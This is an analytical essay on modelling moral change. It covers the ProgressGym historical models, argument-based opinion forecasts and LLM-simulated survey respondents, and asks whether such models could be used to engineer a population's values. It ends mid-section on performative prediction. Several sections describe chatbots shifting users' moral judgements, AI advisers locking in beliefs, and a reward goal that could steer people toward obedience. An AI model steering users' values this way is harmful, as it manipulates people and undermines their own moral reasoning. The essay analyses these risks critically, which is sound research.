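# Using models of moral change to engineer it: the evidence and the safeguards

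## What modelling and engineering moral change mean

Moral change is a shift over time in what a population holds to be right, wrong or important. Slavery is the standard example. Many societies treated it as ordinary for much of history, and almost everyone now condemns it. Historians and philosophers have long tried to explain such shifts, and some AI researchers now train models on old texts to learn how they unfold. Engineering moral change means choosing a direction for a population's values and planning interventions to move them that way. A good model of moral change might help someone do this too, and one research release has made that worry concrete.

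### The ProgressGym release

In *ProgressGym* (June 2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues published 38 gigabytes of text from nine centuries, the earliest from 1221, and 18 historical language models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st. A language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict which word comes next, and can therefore write passages and answer questions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, so that its answers shift towards that text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. If the developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone can download it, run it and fine-tune it.

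The ProgressGym team, based at Peking University and Cornell University, trained copies of Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta had published, each on the writing of one century. Each copy stands in for the people of its time. When the prompt is how God relates to the King, the 13th-century model's output is that God is the ultimate authority and the King is accountable to him, while the 21st-century model's output is that it depends on the culture and the religion.

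AI systems learn from present-day text and from the ratings of present-day people, so they pick up present-day moral errors and repeat them to a very large number of users. Qiu and colleagues feared that this would entrench discriminatory policies, inaction on climate change and moral blind spots that nobody has noticed yet. To prevent this, they proposed progress alignment, a family of methods for learning how human morals have changed and letting an AI system's values keep changing as well.

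Qiu, the project's lead author, made the case more bluntly in *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, an application on Manifund, a website where researchers ask donors for grants. He argued that people are still confused about consciousness and other foundations of ethics, so permanently fixing today's views would be far too early and could be as bad as extinction. The application, which raised nothing, listed experiments on how conversation with AI can "facilitate moral progress in humans" among the possible uses of the money. This extends the aim from the values of AI systems to the values of the people who use them.

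ProgressGym ends with an ethics statement that gives two answers to misuse. The first is that progress alignment is formulated as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. The second is a pledge to condemn any attempt to misuse the dataset and to "work with the research community on whistleblowing for such attempts". Read literally, the pledge covers the dataset but not the models or the algorithms. The statement also releases the code, data and models under a CC-BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt them if they credit the source, but it lists the licence as a term of release and not as an answer to misuse. Later sections test the claim of neutrality, the pledge and the licence.

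According to the project page for PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym*, users can add their own algorithms and their own "judges", the components that set a task and score the result.

### Values and attitudes

People use "values" loosely, which causes confusion when someone reports having changed them. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as beliefs about desirable goals. They carry feeling, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ranked by each person in order of importance. They also apply across situations, whereas an attitude usually concerns a specific action, object or situation. Support for a particular identity card law, for example, is an attitude that may reflect values such as security or freedom, trust in the government of the day, or a combination of all three.

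A shift in opinion on one policy is weak evidence of a shift in values. A British merchant of the 1780s who came to support ending the slave trade may have started to see enslaved Africans as his moral equals. Or he may have read how many sailors died on the ships, or decided that the trade was no longer profitable. He would support ending the trade in each case, but only the first change would also alter his view of slavery on the plantations, or of his own servants. A change in values should show up in many judgements, including ones that nobody tried to influence.

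Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating, and another four with a neutral chatbot. The ratings moved the way the chatbot pushed, and the shift was still there two weeks later. But "values" in the title is too strong a word for what these ratings capture. Participants rated the same scenarios each time, and their views on how harshly to punish the wrongdoers changed by a smaller amount and less consistently. Someone who had come to care less about fairness in general would presumably also want milder punishment for nepotism.

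Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer. They used 20 moral dilemmas and a method that separately scores people's inclination to follow moral rules (deontology) and their inclination to produce the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). A chatbot programmed with either outlook strengthened the matching inclination in its users and left the other roughly unchanged. In the first experiment, with 124 people, most of the effect remained after two weeks, but participants had discussed those same 20 dilemmas with the chatbot and may simply have remembered their conclusions. A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because the shift carried over to how people judged social and political policies.

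### Moral progress and the case of abolition

Moral change can go in any direction, whereas moral progress is change that counts as an improvement by some stated standard. Philosophers disagree about the standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Progress* sets out three ways of finding one. Dale Jamieson starts from clear cases, such as the abolition of slavery and the reduction of poverty, and requires any theory of progress to fit them, though he concedes that his list may owe something to the liberal culture he lives in. Philip Kitcher and Elizabeth Anderson ask whether a society has become better at noticing moral problems and solving them together with the people affected. Moral realists believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and therefore that progress consists in discovering them. Abolition counts as progress on all three accounts, but most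 of the changes that someone might want to engineer today would not qualify so easily.

The history of abolition also suggests that moral argument alone may not bring about such changes. Kwame Anthony Appiah, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that the belief that the slave trade was wrong had spread widely long before Britain abolished it, and that collective honour and shame drove abolition. Anderson stresses social movements, because a good argument seldom corrects the moral blindness of people who hold unaccountable power. Julia Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress*, treats changes in belief and changes in institutions and practices as deeply intertwined.

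If they are right, someone who tried to produce a change of this size only by altering people's stated beliefs could change those beliefs and still leave the practice in place. Something like this has happened with factory farming. Many people in Western societies find it hard to justify, but most still buy its products.

### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which present values become hard to revise. If chatbots had existed in 1700 and had learned their morals from the books of the day, they would have told every user who asked that slavery was normal, and they would have seemed impartial. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author as ProgressGym, gives slavery and racism as examples of the kind of harmful belief on which a population could converge in this way. In that paper, lock-in also involves a loss of variety, as rival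 beliefs become marginal or disappear.

The term originally applied to whole societies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) credits it to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who had advanced AI in mind. The paper adapts it to a single person whom an AI system keeps "unnaturally" attached to one set of preferences. If the same system is used everywhere for long enough, it can have this effect on a whole society.

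*The Lock-in Hypothesis* includes a simple mathematical model of the mechanism. A group of people each try to estimate some unknown quantity, and one AI adviser serves them all. The adviser collects everyone's current belief, combines the beliefs and announces the result. Each person takes the announcement as fresh evidence, although their own belief is already in it, and so counts that belief twice. The adviser then learns from the inflated confidence and passes it on. Let $N$ be the number of people plus the adviser, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the adviser gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's. The group settles on a false answer whenever

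$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1, so fairly modest trust will do.

The model assumes a correct answer, which many moral questions may not have, so it applies to values only by analogy. It also leaves out fact-checking and anything the adviser learns from sources other than its users, and Qiu and colleagues accept that these work against the effect it describes. Their evidence from real use is mixed. In a large collection of logged conversations, the variety of ideas in people's messages fell abruptly after some new versions of GPT came out and stayed lower, but in some cases it rose over time.

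Trust may strengthen the feedback loop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which a user comes to trust and rely more on an assistant that closely matches their preferences, and this growing reliance ties them to the older preferences that the assistant first learned.

### Describing, forecasting and causing

A historical language model could be used for three different purposes. The first is to describe past change, for example by measuring how the prominence of religion in English writing rose and fell between the 13th and 21st centuries. The second is to forecast what people will believe later by extrapolating from the historical record. The third is to cause a change that someone has chosen.

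A model can predict an outcome well without showing how to change it. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) give a medical example in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. An algorithm may predict very well which patients with heart failure will die within five years, and previous hospital stays may be among its best predictors. That doesn't mean that keeping patients out of hospital would save lives. A stable pattern is enough to make the prediction, but choosing a treatment requires working out what would happen if patients received it, which takes some knowledge of what causes what.

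Predicting moral change likewise doesn't show what would cause it. Opposition to slavery may have grown in the same decades as newspaper reading, and a model could use one to predict the other without showing whether more newspapers would have hastened abolition. Hernán and colleagues allow an exception for systems with known rules, such as the board game Go, where a program can test the effects of each move by playing millions of games. Societies have no such known rules. ProgressGym also lists the fact that human history happens only once among the difficulties of its own approach.

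Randomised experiments are the best way to avoid the problem, at least for small questions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 adults in Britain across two experiments. They randomly assigned participants to talk either with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition or, in the control group, with one that discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Random assignment made the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, measured or not, so the conversation is the only systematic difference that could explain a gap in signatures.

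The effect is the size of that gap, measured in percentage points. If 10 in every 100 people in a control group sign a petition and 30 in every 100 in the other group do, the effect is 20 percentage points, even though the rate is three times that of the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues found effects of 12.8 points in their first experiment and 19.7 in their second.

Those figures are behaviour effects, since signing a petition is an action. An attitude effect is a change in what people say they think. The experiments measured both, and the versions of the chatbot that most raised support for a petition were not the ones that gained the most signatures. A message's effect on behaviour therefore has to be measured directly.

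### What engineering a change would take

An experiment of this kind measures the average short-term effect of one message on one group of people. Moving a population's values in a chosen direction takes much more. It has four requirements, and strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. ProgressGym's formal framework represents the first three as a scoring rule, a rule for how human values respond to an AI system, and a set of messages the system can send.

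1. A target. Someone has to decide which values should move and in which direction, and find a measure that would reveal whether they had. "A fairer society" is too vague to plan with. A narrow measure brings the opposite danger, since a campaign can push up the answers to one survey question and leave the underlying value alone.

2. A model of how people respond. It has to estimate what people with given values will come to hold after a given message, law or experience, compared with what they would have held without it. A forecast of where opinion is heading supplies only the second half of that comparison.

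3. A channel that reaches them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to sit through a conversation of about seven minutes, and they suspect that getting such attention outside a paid survey is the main bottleneck, more than the choice of persuasive technique. In ProgressGym the problem does not arise, because the simulated person always answers.

4. Effects that last. Both of the chatbot experiments on moral judgement stopped checking after about two weeks. The British campaign against slavery took decades, against organised opposition, and an engineered change would likewise have to outlast rival messages and then pass to people who never saw the original one. Durability also brings back the danger that ProgressGym was built to avert, since a chosen change that nobody could later undo would itself be a case of value lock-in.

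## How systems model moral change and how accurate they are

Researchers have modelled moral change in three main ways. Some train language models on the writing of past centuries. Some use the reasons people can give for opinions to predict which opinions will spread. Others build simulated respondents, which are language models that answer surveys in place of people. Forecasts based on reasons have the best record on real shifts in opinion, though they were far off on some issues that sudden events had disrupted.

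### How ProgressGym represents a century

Qiu and colleagues drew ProgressGym's historical texts, mostly books and legal documents, from four digital collections. Scans of old books are full of errors, so the team ran automatic filters that removed about 15% of the characters, then had a small modern language model clean up the rest. They also told the model to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. This made the texts easier to learn from, but the modern wording may have introduced some modern assumptions.

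Each century has two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A model trained only on raw text tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so the team added a second round of training on about 3,000 questions with answers. They used GPT-4 to select questions and answers that were morally neutral and could have come from any century, so that this round would not reintroduce modern values.

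To compare centuries, the team gave each model a questionnaire of 5,104 questions, expanded from 1,868 in existing tests of moral judgement and worldview. In one question, a student has missed a graded assignment and can either accept the situation or tell the professor about a family tragedy. The score is how likely the model is to choose the honest option, averaged over several wordings because a small change in wording can change a language model's answer. Averages like this give each model a profile of 19 numbers, which cover traits such as honesty, loyalty to one's group and how traditional the model's worldview is.

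ProgressGym measures how close two profiles $u$ and $v$ are by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of overall size. Two profiles with the same proportions score 1. When all the entries are positive, as likelihoods are, even quite different profiles can score high. For example, if one two-entry profile has honesty at 0.9 and loyalty at 0.5, and another has the numbers swapped, their similarity is still 0.85 even though their priorities are reversed.

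### The three tasks

PG-Follow tests whether an AI system can keep up with changing values. At each step, the system questions the model of one century, trains on the answers, then moves to the next century. Its score is the sum of the similarities between its own profile and that of each century in turn, with a maximum of 8.

PG-Predict gives the system the same information but rewards it for resembling later centuries. For each century, the score counts the system's best match with that century or any later one. A system that resembles the 21st century therefore earns credit for every century, while one that resembles only the 13th earns full credit once. The maximum score is 45. In this task, "progress" means resemblance to whatever came later.

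In PG-Coevolve, the AI system also influences the people. The researchers fine-tune the simulated human first on answers from the next century's model, to represent ordinary historical change, and then on the AI system's answers, to represent its influence. They score the simulated human's profile by the same rule as in PG-Predict. This task is the closest to engineering moral change but also the least realistic. Qiu and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest simulation they could, and it uses no data on how real people respond to an AI system, so a high score shows only that one language model has shifted another.

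### How the extrapolation works

Qiu and colleagues compared two strategies. Simple following, which they call lifelong alignment, trains the AI system on each century's preferences as they arrive. Extrapolation estimates where the preferences are heading and trains the system on the estimate.

For every question, the data record which of two answers a century's model prefers, with +1 for the first and -1 for the second. Extrapolation fits a curve through the last few of these values and reads it some centuries ahead. The degree of the curve is $M$, so $M=1$ is a straight line and $M=2$ a quadratic, and $K$ is the number of centuries ahead. Theorem 1 in the paper's appendix uses the unique curve of degree $M$ through the latest $M+1$ values. The theorem covers the whole training objective, but the same weights apply to a single preference. If $n$ is the current century and $w_j$ the preference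 in century $j$, the prediction is

$$\hat{w}_{n+K}=\sum_{j=n-M}^{n} w_j \prod_{\substack{k=n-M\\ k\neq j}}^{n}\frac{(n+K)-k}{j-k}.$$

(The paper's main text sets the $M$-th difference to zero, which would make the curve one degree lower. The theorem is the better guide, because Qiu and colleagues treat simple following as the case $M=0$.)

Suppose the question is whether a servant must obey an unjust master. Last century's model said yes (-1) and this century's says no (+1). A straight line read one century ahead gives

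$$2(1)-(-1)=3.$$

Now suppose the last three centuries answered yes, yes and no. A quadratic read two centuries ahead gives

$$6(1)-8(-1)+3(-1)=6+8-3=11.$$

The algorithm treats the result, 11, as a weight, since a person can't prefer an answer 11 times. The weight sets how many times the question is copied into the training data. Qiu and colleagues cap the number of copies at five, so this question is copied five times.

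A quadratic fitted to three points tends to predict that a settled change will reverse. If the last three answers were yes, no and no, it gives $6-8-3=-5$, a strong prediction that people will go back to saying yes. This matters because many moral changes do settle, as the condemnation of slavery has.

### What the experiments found

The team combined each strategy with two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the AI system to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the system directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a second model. The table gives the best score for each combination.

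| Strategy | Follow, DPO | Follow, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple following | 7.03 | 4.28 | 31.68 | 23.25 | 36.65 | 38.65 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.95 | 6.24 | 31.33 | 27.16 | 36.54 | failed |
| Quadratic, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 6.75 | 30.07 | 29.49 | 38.96 | failed |
| Full marks | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

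Surprisingly, simple following often did as well as extrapolation or better. With DPO, it did best even on PG-Predict, the task that extrapolation was designed for. With RLHF, quadratic extrapolation did best on both PG-Predict and PG-Follow, although looking two centuries ahead should be a handicap on PG-Follow, where the task is to match the present. Linear extrapolation never did best.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the quadratic's success with RLHF to stability. Repeated training can wreck a model's ability to follow instructions, and a round with no usable answers scores zero. One version of the straight-line method scored only 0.58 out of 8 on PG-Follow with RLHF. Some of the differences in the table therefore reflect how much each method damaged the model and have little to do with moral change. The team ran only the 8-billion-parameter models and called the results "merely exploratory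 and far from conclusive".

The high scores with DPO are also hard to interpret. Cosine similarity can be high even when the match is imperfect, and the results include no score for a system that never updates. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of a 7.03 comes from tracking historical change and how much from the centuries' profiles already being similar.

On the questions about moral foundations, the models for all nine centuries had very similar profiles. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But all nine models started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and further training may not have changed them much. The team accept that their human proxy models have limited ability to reflect historical trends, and they trained a second set hoping to do better.

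Almost all the texts are in English, and legal documents make up about two-thirds of the collection by number of characters. Qiu and colleagues warn that the mix of sources changes over time, which can look like a change in values. If one century's surviving texts are mostly sermons and a later century's are mostly court rulings, religion will appear to fade even if people are just as devout. And since there is only one history, the record provides only nine data points per question.

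Extrapolation can't produce a new moral idea, which is its most important limit for forecasting. It can only strengthen, weaken or reverse existing preferences on questions already in the questionnaire. Someone extrapolating from the 17th century might have predicted milder treatment of slaves, but would have had more trouble predicting the idea of universal human rights. Qiu and colleagues call this a foundational challenge, because new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress. They suggest also using AI systems to reason about moral philosophy, but they did not test this.

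### Newer historical models

The ProgressGym scores date from 2024, and several later teams have dropped its method of retraining a modern model. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Underwood and colleagues that prompting or light fine-tuning does not convincingly reproduce a period's prose. Prompting also does not reliably remove knowledge from after the period, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). A model can instead be trained from scratch on old text alone. Talkie, among the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930.

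Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *A Language Model from 1913* on 54 billion tokens of historical text. When they taught it to answer questions, they allowed only words that appear in the historical sources, to keep modern ideas out. They also built a test of 2,344 events to check whether the model knows about events before its cutoff and is ignorant of later ones. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a similar model for Classical Chinese, begins to address ProgressGym's reliance on English.

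Models trained only on historical text are better evidence about a period because their training data contains no modern views. But a model whose training text ends in 1913 gives only a single snapshot. Studying change would require a series of models with different cutoff dates, and the earlier the cutoff, the less text there is to train on.

A good imitation of old texts may not capture what people believed. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models can answer like, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s, raises this doubt and notes that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour. The views that are hardest to recover are often those of the people who matter most to the history of morals, such as enslaved people, few of whom had the chance to publish a book.

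*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses equations and simulations to work out how norms would evolve among people who use AI frequently, without imitating anyone. The researchers propose such models as a quick way to test hypotheses before running large and costly simulations with AI agents. Such a model can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but researchers still have to check whether real people behave as assumed.

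### Predicting opinion from arguments

A group at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm has a much simpler theory, which needs no language model. It starts from a distinction psychologists make between moral reasons about harm, fairness and liberty, which matter to almost everyone, and those about loyalty, authority and purity, which matter mainly to conservatives. In the debate over gay marriage, for example, supporters usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. If people occasionally change their minds when they hear the kind of argument they care about, then opinions supported by good arguments about harm, fairness and liberty should spread.

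Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set this out as a small mathematical model. At each step, a person has a small probability $d$ of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. A liberal who hears the better-supported side switches to it with probability $s$, but a liberal who hears the other side switches with only $(1-a)s$, where $a$ is the size of the advantage. Conservatives switch with probability $s$ in either direction, so the arguments themselves don't favour either side among them. They follow all the same, because they hear the spreading opinion more and more often:

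$$c_{t+1}-c_t=d\,s\,q\,(l_t-c_t)$$

Here $l_t$ and $c_t$ are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the better-supported opinion at time $t$, and $q$ is the share of liberals in the population. If $q = 0.5$, $ds = 0.1$ and liberals are 10 percentage points ahead, support among conservatives rises by half a percentage point in one step.

Using the theory requires measuring which side has the better arguments. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) asked 568 Americans about issues from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Participants first gave their position on an issue, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. They then ticked the arguments that supported their answer, followed by those they expected someone on the other side to choose.

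The argument advantage of an opinion is the share of people who tick an argument for it minus the share who tick the same argument for the opposite opinion, averaged over the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. If 60% tick "someone is denied his or her rights" for one side and 20% for the other, that argument contributes 0.4. Vartanova and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives largely agreed on which arguments applied to which opinions, as did men and women, and samples from the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil. This suggests that the score does not just reflect the politics of the sample, as it would if people saw fairness only on their own side.

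### How well the argument forecasts did

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, turned the argument advantage $A$ into a forecast. If $y_T$ is the share of people who hold an opinion now, the forecast $\tau$ time steps later is

$$\operatorname{logit}(y_{T+\tau})=\operatorname{logit}(y_T)+(\alpha+\beta A)\,\tau, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(y)=\ln\frac{y}{1-y}.$$

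The logit keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%. The researchers estimated the two constants from past trends up to 2018 and got $\alpha=0.00$ and $\beta=0.24$. An opinion with an argument advantage of 0.5 therefore gains 0.12 logits per time step. That takes it from 50% to 53%. Starting from 90%, it reaches only 91%, because few people are left to persuade.

They first tested the method on the past, using data up to 2010 to predict support for 63 moral opinions in 2018. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for continuing each opinion's past trend and 6.7 for assuming no change. This is a good result, but the argument ratings came from surveys done well after 2010, so the test was not blind.

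In a much stricter test, the researchers published their method and predictions before the next survey's results came out. The pandemic delayed that survey to 2021, moved it from face-to-face interviews to the web and cut the response rate from 60% to 17%. The forecast got the direction of change right for 68% of the 60 opinions it covered, compared with 50% for guessing. It explained only 13% of the variation in how much opinions changed. Its typical error was 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change, and continuing past trends did as well as the forecast.

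The largest errors were on opinions connected with two events, the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. On free speech for people who advocate a military overthrow of the government, the forecast missed by about 13 points. When Strimling and colleagues left out 14 items linked to these events, the forecast got the direction right for 76% of the remaining items, explained 39% of the variation, and was now more accurate than the trend. They chose those items after seeing the results, so these figures are weaker evidence. Opinion on spanking children, which is unrelated to either event, also moved by more than 11 points.

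The theory's predictions also held up reasonably well outside the United States. Strimling and colleagues compared argument advantages with changes in opinion on 33 issues, using survey data from 94 societies. In the two parts of the test they had planned in advance, the correlations were 0.87 across ten issues and 0.54 across fifteen. The correlation across all 33 issues was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in how fast opinions changed. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest, but support for equal rights for immigrants fell despite an advantage almost as large.

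It is less certain that arguments cause these changes. The researchers measured the arguments near the end of the period they were explaining. As homosexuality became more accepted, people may have become used to hearing about it in terms of fairness, so growing acceptance may have produced the argument advantage rather than resulted from it. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time. This objection applies less to the 2021 forecast, which was made in advance, but that forecast did no better than a trend line.

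Experiments on the mechanism have given mixed results. The most direct support comes from Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, who gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. They tested whether arguments about care and fairness can sway everyone while those about loyalty, authority and purity sway mainly conservatives. Their results supported the theory, but they tested immediate persuasion, and the theory is about changes over decades.

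### Simulated respondents

A language model can also simulate a particular living person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. They have since updated the study to use Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic.

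The test was whether the simulation gave the same answers as the real person to questions from the General Social Survey. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later. Their consistency sets a realistic upper limit on how accurate the simulation can be.

| Method | Answers matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
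| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, party and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this work became known for its figure of 85%, which *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) also cites. This figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's consistency when they answer the same questions again. On that scale, the best simulation now reaches 92%, but always choosing the most common answer reaches 75%. The interviews add information about individuals. A simulation based only on demographic facts, the cheapest kind to build in large numbers, is barely more accurate than always choosing the most common answer.

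Simulations can also predict single answers accurately but get the relationships between answers wrong. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26 in the real sample, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the best ones. Simulated people are more consistent partisans than real people. This could mislead anyone testing whether a message had changed a value or just a single attitude, because a shift on one issue may carry over to others more easily in the simulation than in real life.

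Predicting how people will respond to a message is harder than predicting what they already think. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and simulations of them. The simulations were good at telling large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.92 for the best version, but the typical effect was 4.9 times too large in the best simulations and 8.2 times too large in those based on demographics. In one experiment, the real participants showed no detectable effect, while the demographic simulations showed a clear positive one and the simulations based on survey answers showed a clear negative one. Five experiments are too few to establish how far these results generalise.

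*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites more encouraging research, in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the opposing case. A simulation can match the opinions of every group in a country and still be wrong about what would change those opinions.

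Simulations of whole populations have a smaller advantage over simpler methods than you would expect from their accuracy figures. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, a model small enough to run on a laptop got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary statistical model using demographic facts.

Simulated people can also appear to change their minds when nothing has happened to them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares real people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, with simulated people who did the same. The real people switched sides 8.1% of the time. In standard simulations with one model, the simulated people switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, and a new method reduced this to 7.4%.

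Changes over years are even harder to model. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes language models as weak at modelling sequences over time, and uses an American survey that followed the same people from 1986 to 2019 as a test. Moral change happens on that timescale, but a two-hour interview records a person on a single day.

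## How a model of moral change could be used to steer it

ProgressGym's mathematical model treats moral change as something an AI system can influence, so it could be used to steer people's values as well as forecast them.

### One problem, two goals

Qiu and colleagues wrote progress alignment as a decision problem of the kind that researchers use to train programs that play games or control robots. It has four main parts:

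- The state $s$ is what people value at a given time.
- The action $a$ is whatever the AI system says to them.
- The transition rule $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that people with values $s$ will go on to hold values $s'$ if the system does $a$.
- The goal $U$ is a score for the whole sequence of states and actions.

Two further parts describe what the system can observe, since it sees people's answers and never their values directly. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected score:

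$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\dots)\big].$$

This works in the same way whatever $U$ rewards. PG-Coevolve, for example, rewards the system when the simulated human's 19-number profile, $\phi(s_n)$, resembles those of later centuries. Someone who wanted a more obedient population could write down a profile $v$ with a high number for respect for authority, and use this goal instead:

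$$U_v=\sum_n \cos\big(\phi(s_n),v\big).$$

The states, the actions and the transition rule are unchanged, but the problem is now how to make people obedient.

PG-Coevolve already rewards shifting people's moral views, but the people are simulated, the direction of the shift comes from history, and the purpose is to keep AI systems from holding back moral change.

### Does value-neutrality prevent misuse?

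The ProgressGym ethics statement presents value-neutrality as a precaution against misuse. Neutrality keeps the researchers' moral preferences out of the framework, which matters because few people would want a small research group to decide where everyone's morals should go. But the people most likely to misuse a tool are its other users, and a neutral framework lets them choose the goal. ProgressGym is designed to allow this, since each new challenge specifies its own $T$ and $U$, and the team invites outsiders to contribute challenges.

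The framework is also less neutral than the statement suggests. Two of its three tasks treat resemblance to later centuries as progress, so if racism hardened from one century to the next, a system would score better by becoming more racist. The formula for scoring the moral questionnaire uses the likelihood of choosing the "progressively-inclined" answer, so someone had to decide which answer that was.

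The best defense of ProgressGym comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which sets out a similar framework for people whose preferences change in response to an AI system. Advertisers, political campaigns and therapists already influence people on purpose. Anyone who wants an AI system to do the same can reward it for the outcome they want, without this theory. Building a system that avoids influencing people in unwanted ways is much harder and requires a model of how they change.

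The same paper gives a reason to doubt that any framework could rule out bad goals by its form alone. In its main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and be glad of afterwards. The numbers could be the same if the system introduced him to opera instead, and most people would call that an education. The mathematics doesn't show whether the earlier or the later Bob should decide.

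The reply is that manipulators don't need the framework. I find this convincing as a defence of publishing the theory, but it doesn't show that neutrality is a safeguard against them. ProgressGym also supplies data, trained models and code. How much these would help a manipulator depends on what they reveal about the causes of moral change.

### What the historical record leaves out

They reveal very little. In PG-Follow and PG-Predict, the transition rule is

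$$T(s_{n+1}\mid s_n,a_n)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_{n+1}=\hat{s}_{n+1}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat{s}_{n+1}$ is the historical language model for the next century. The action $a_n$ has no effect on the result. Whatever the AI system tells the people of the 15th century, the 16th century follows exactly as it did in the record. With the goal $U_v$, every policy would get the same score, so there would be nothing to plan. A system can learn from these tasks where values drifted, but nothing about what moved them.

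In PG-Coevolve, the AI system's actions affect the simulated human, but that human is a language model that trains on whatever the system tells it. A real person can ignore a message, argue with it or change their view in the opposite direction.

More historical data would not necessarily fill the gap. Suppose that support for some moral opinion rose by 2 points a year for decades, while campaigners kept up a steady level of activity. At least three explanations fit the record perfectly:

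| Rise without any campaign | Effect of the campaign | Observed rise | Rise if the campaign doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0 points | 2 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 points | -1 point | 2 points | 1 point |

All three models give the same forecast if the campaign carries on as before, but different forecasts if someone changes it. Another fifty years of the same campaigning would not show which is right. Testing them would require campaigning that varied for reasons unrelated to anything else affecting opinion. History rarely provides this, because real movements tend to grow when the public is already coming round to them.

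Qiu and colleagues note that a system trained by trial and error would need realistic synthetic data, because there is only one human history. But whoever made that data would have to decide how people respond to each action, which is the missing information.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey a field that studies predictions which change the thing they predict. Let $\theta_0$ be the predictive model now in use, $\theta$ a possible replacement, and $D(\theta)$ the data that people would generate if $\theta$ were in use. The replacement's prediction error once in use is then

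$$\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))=\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta_0))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta_0))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

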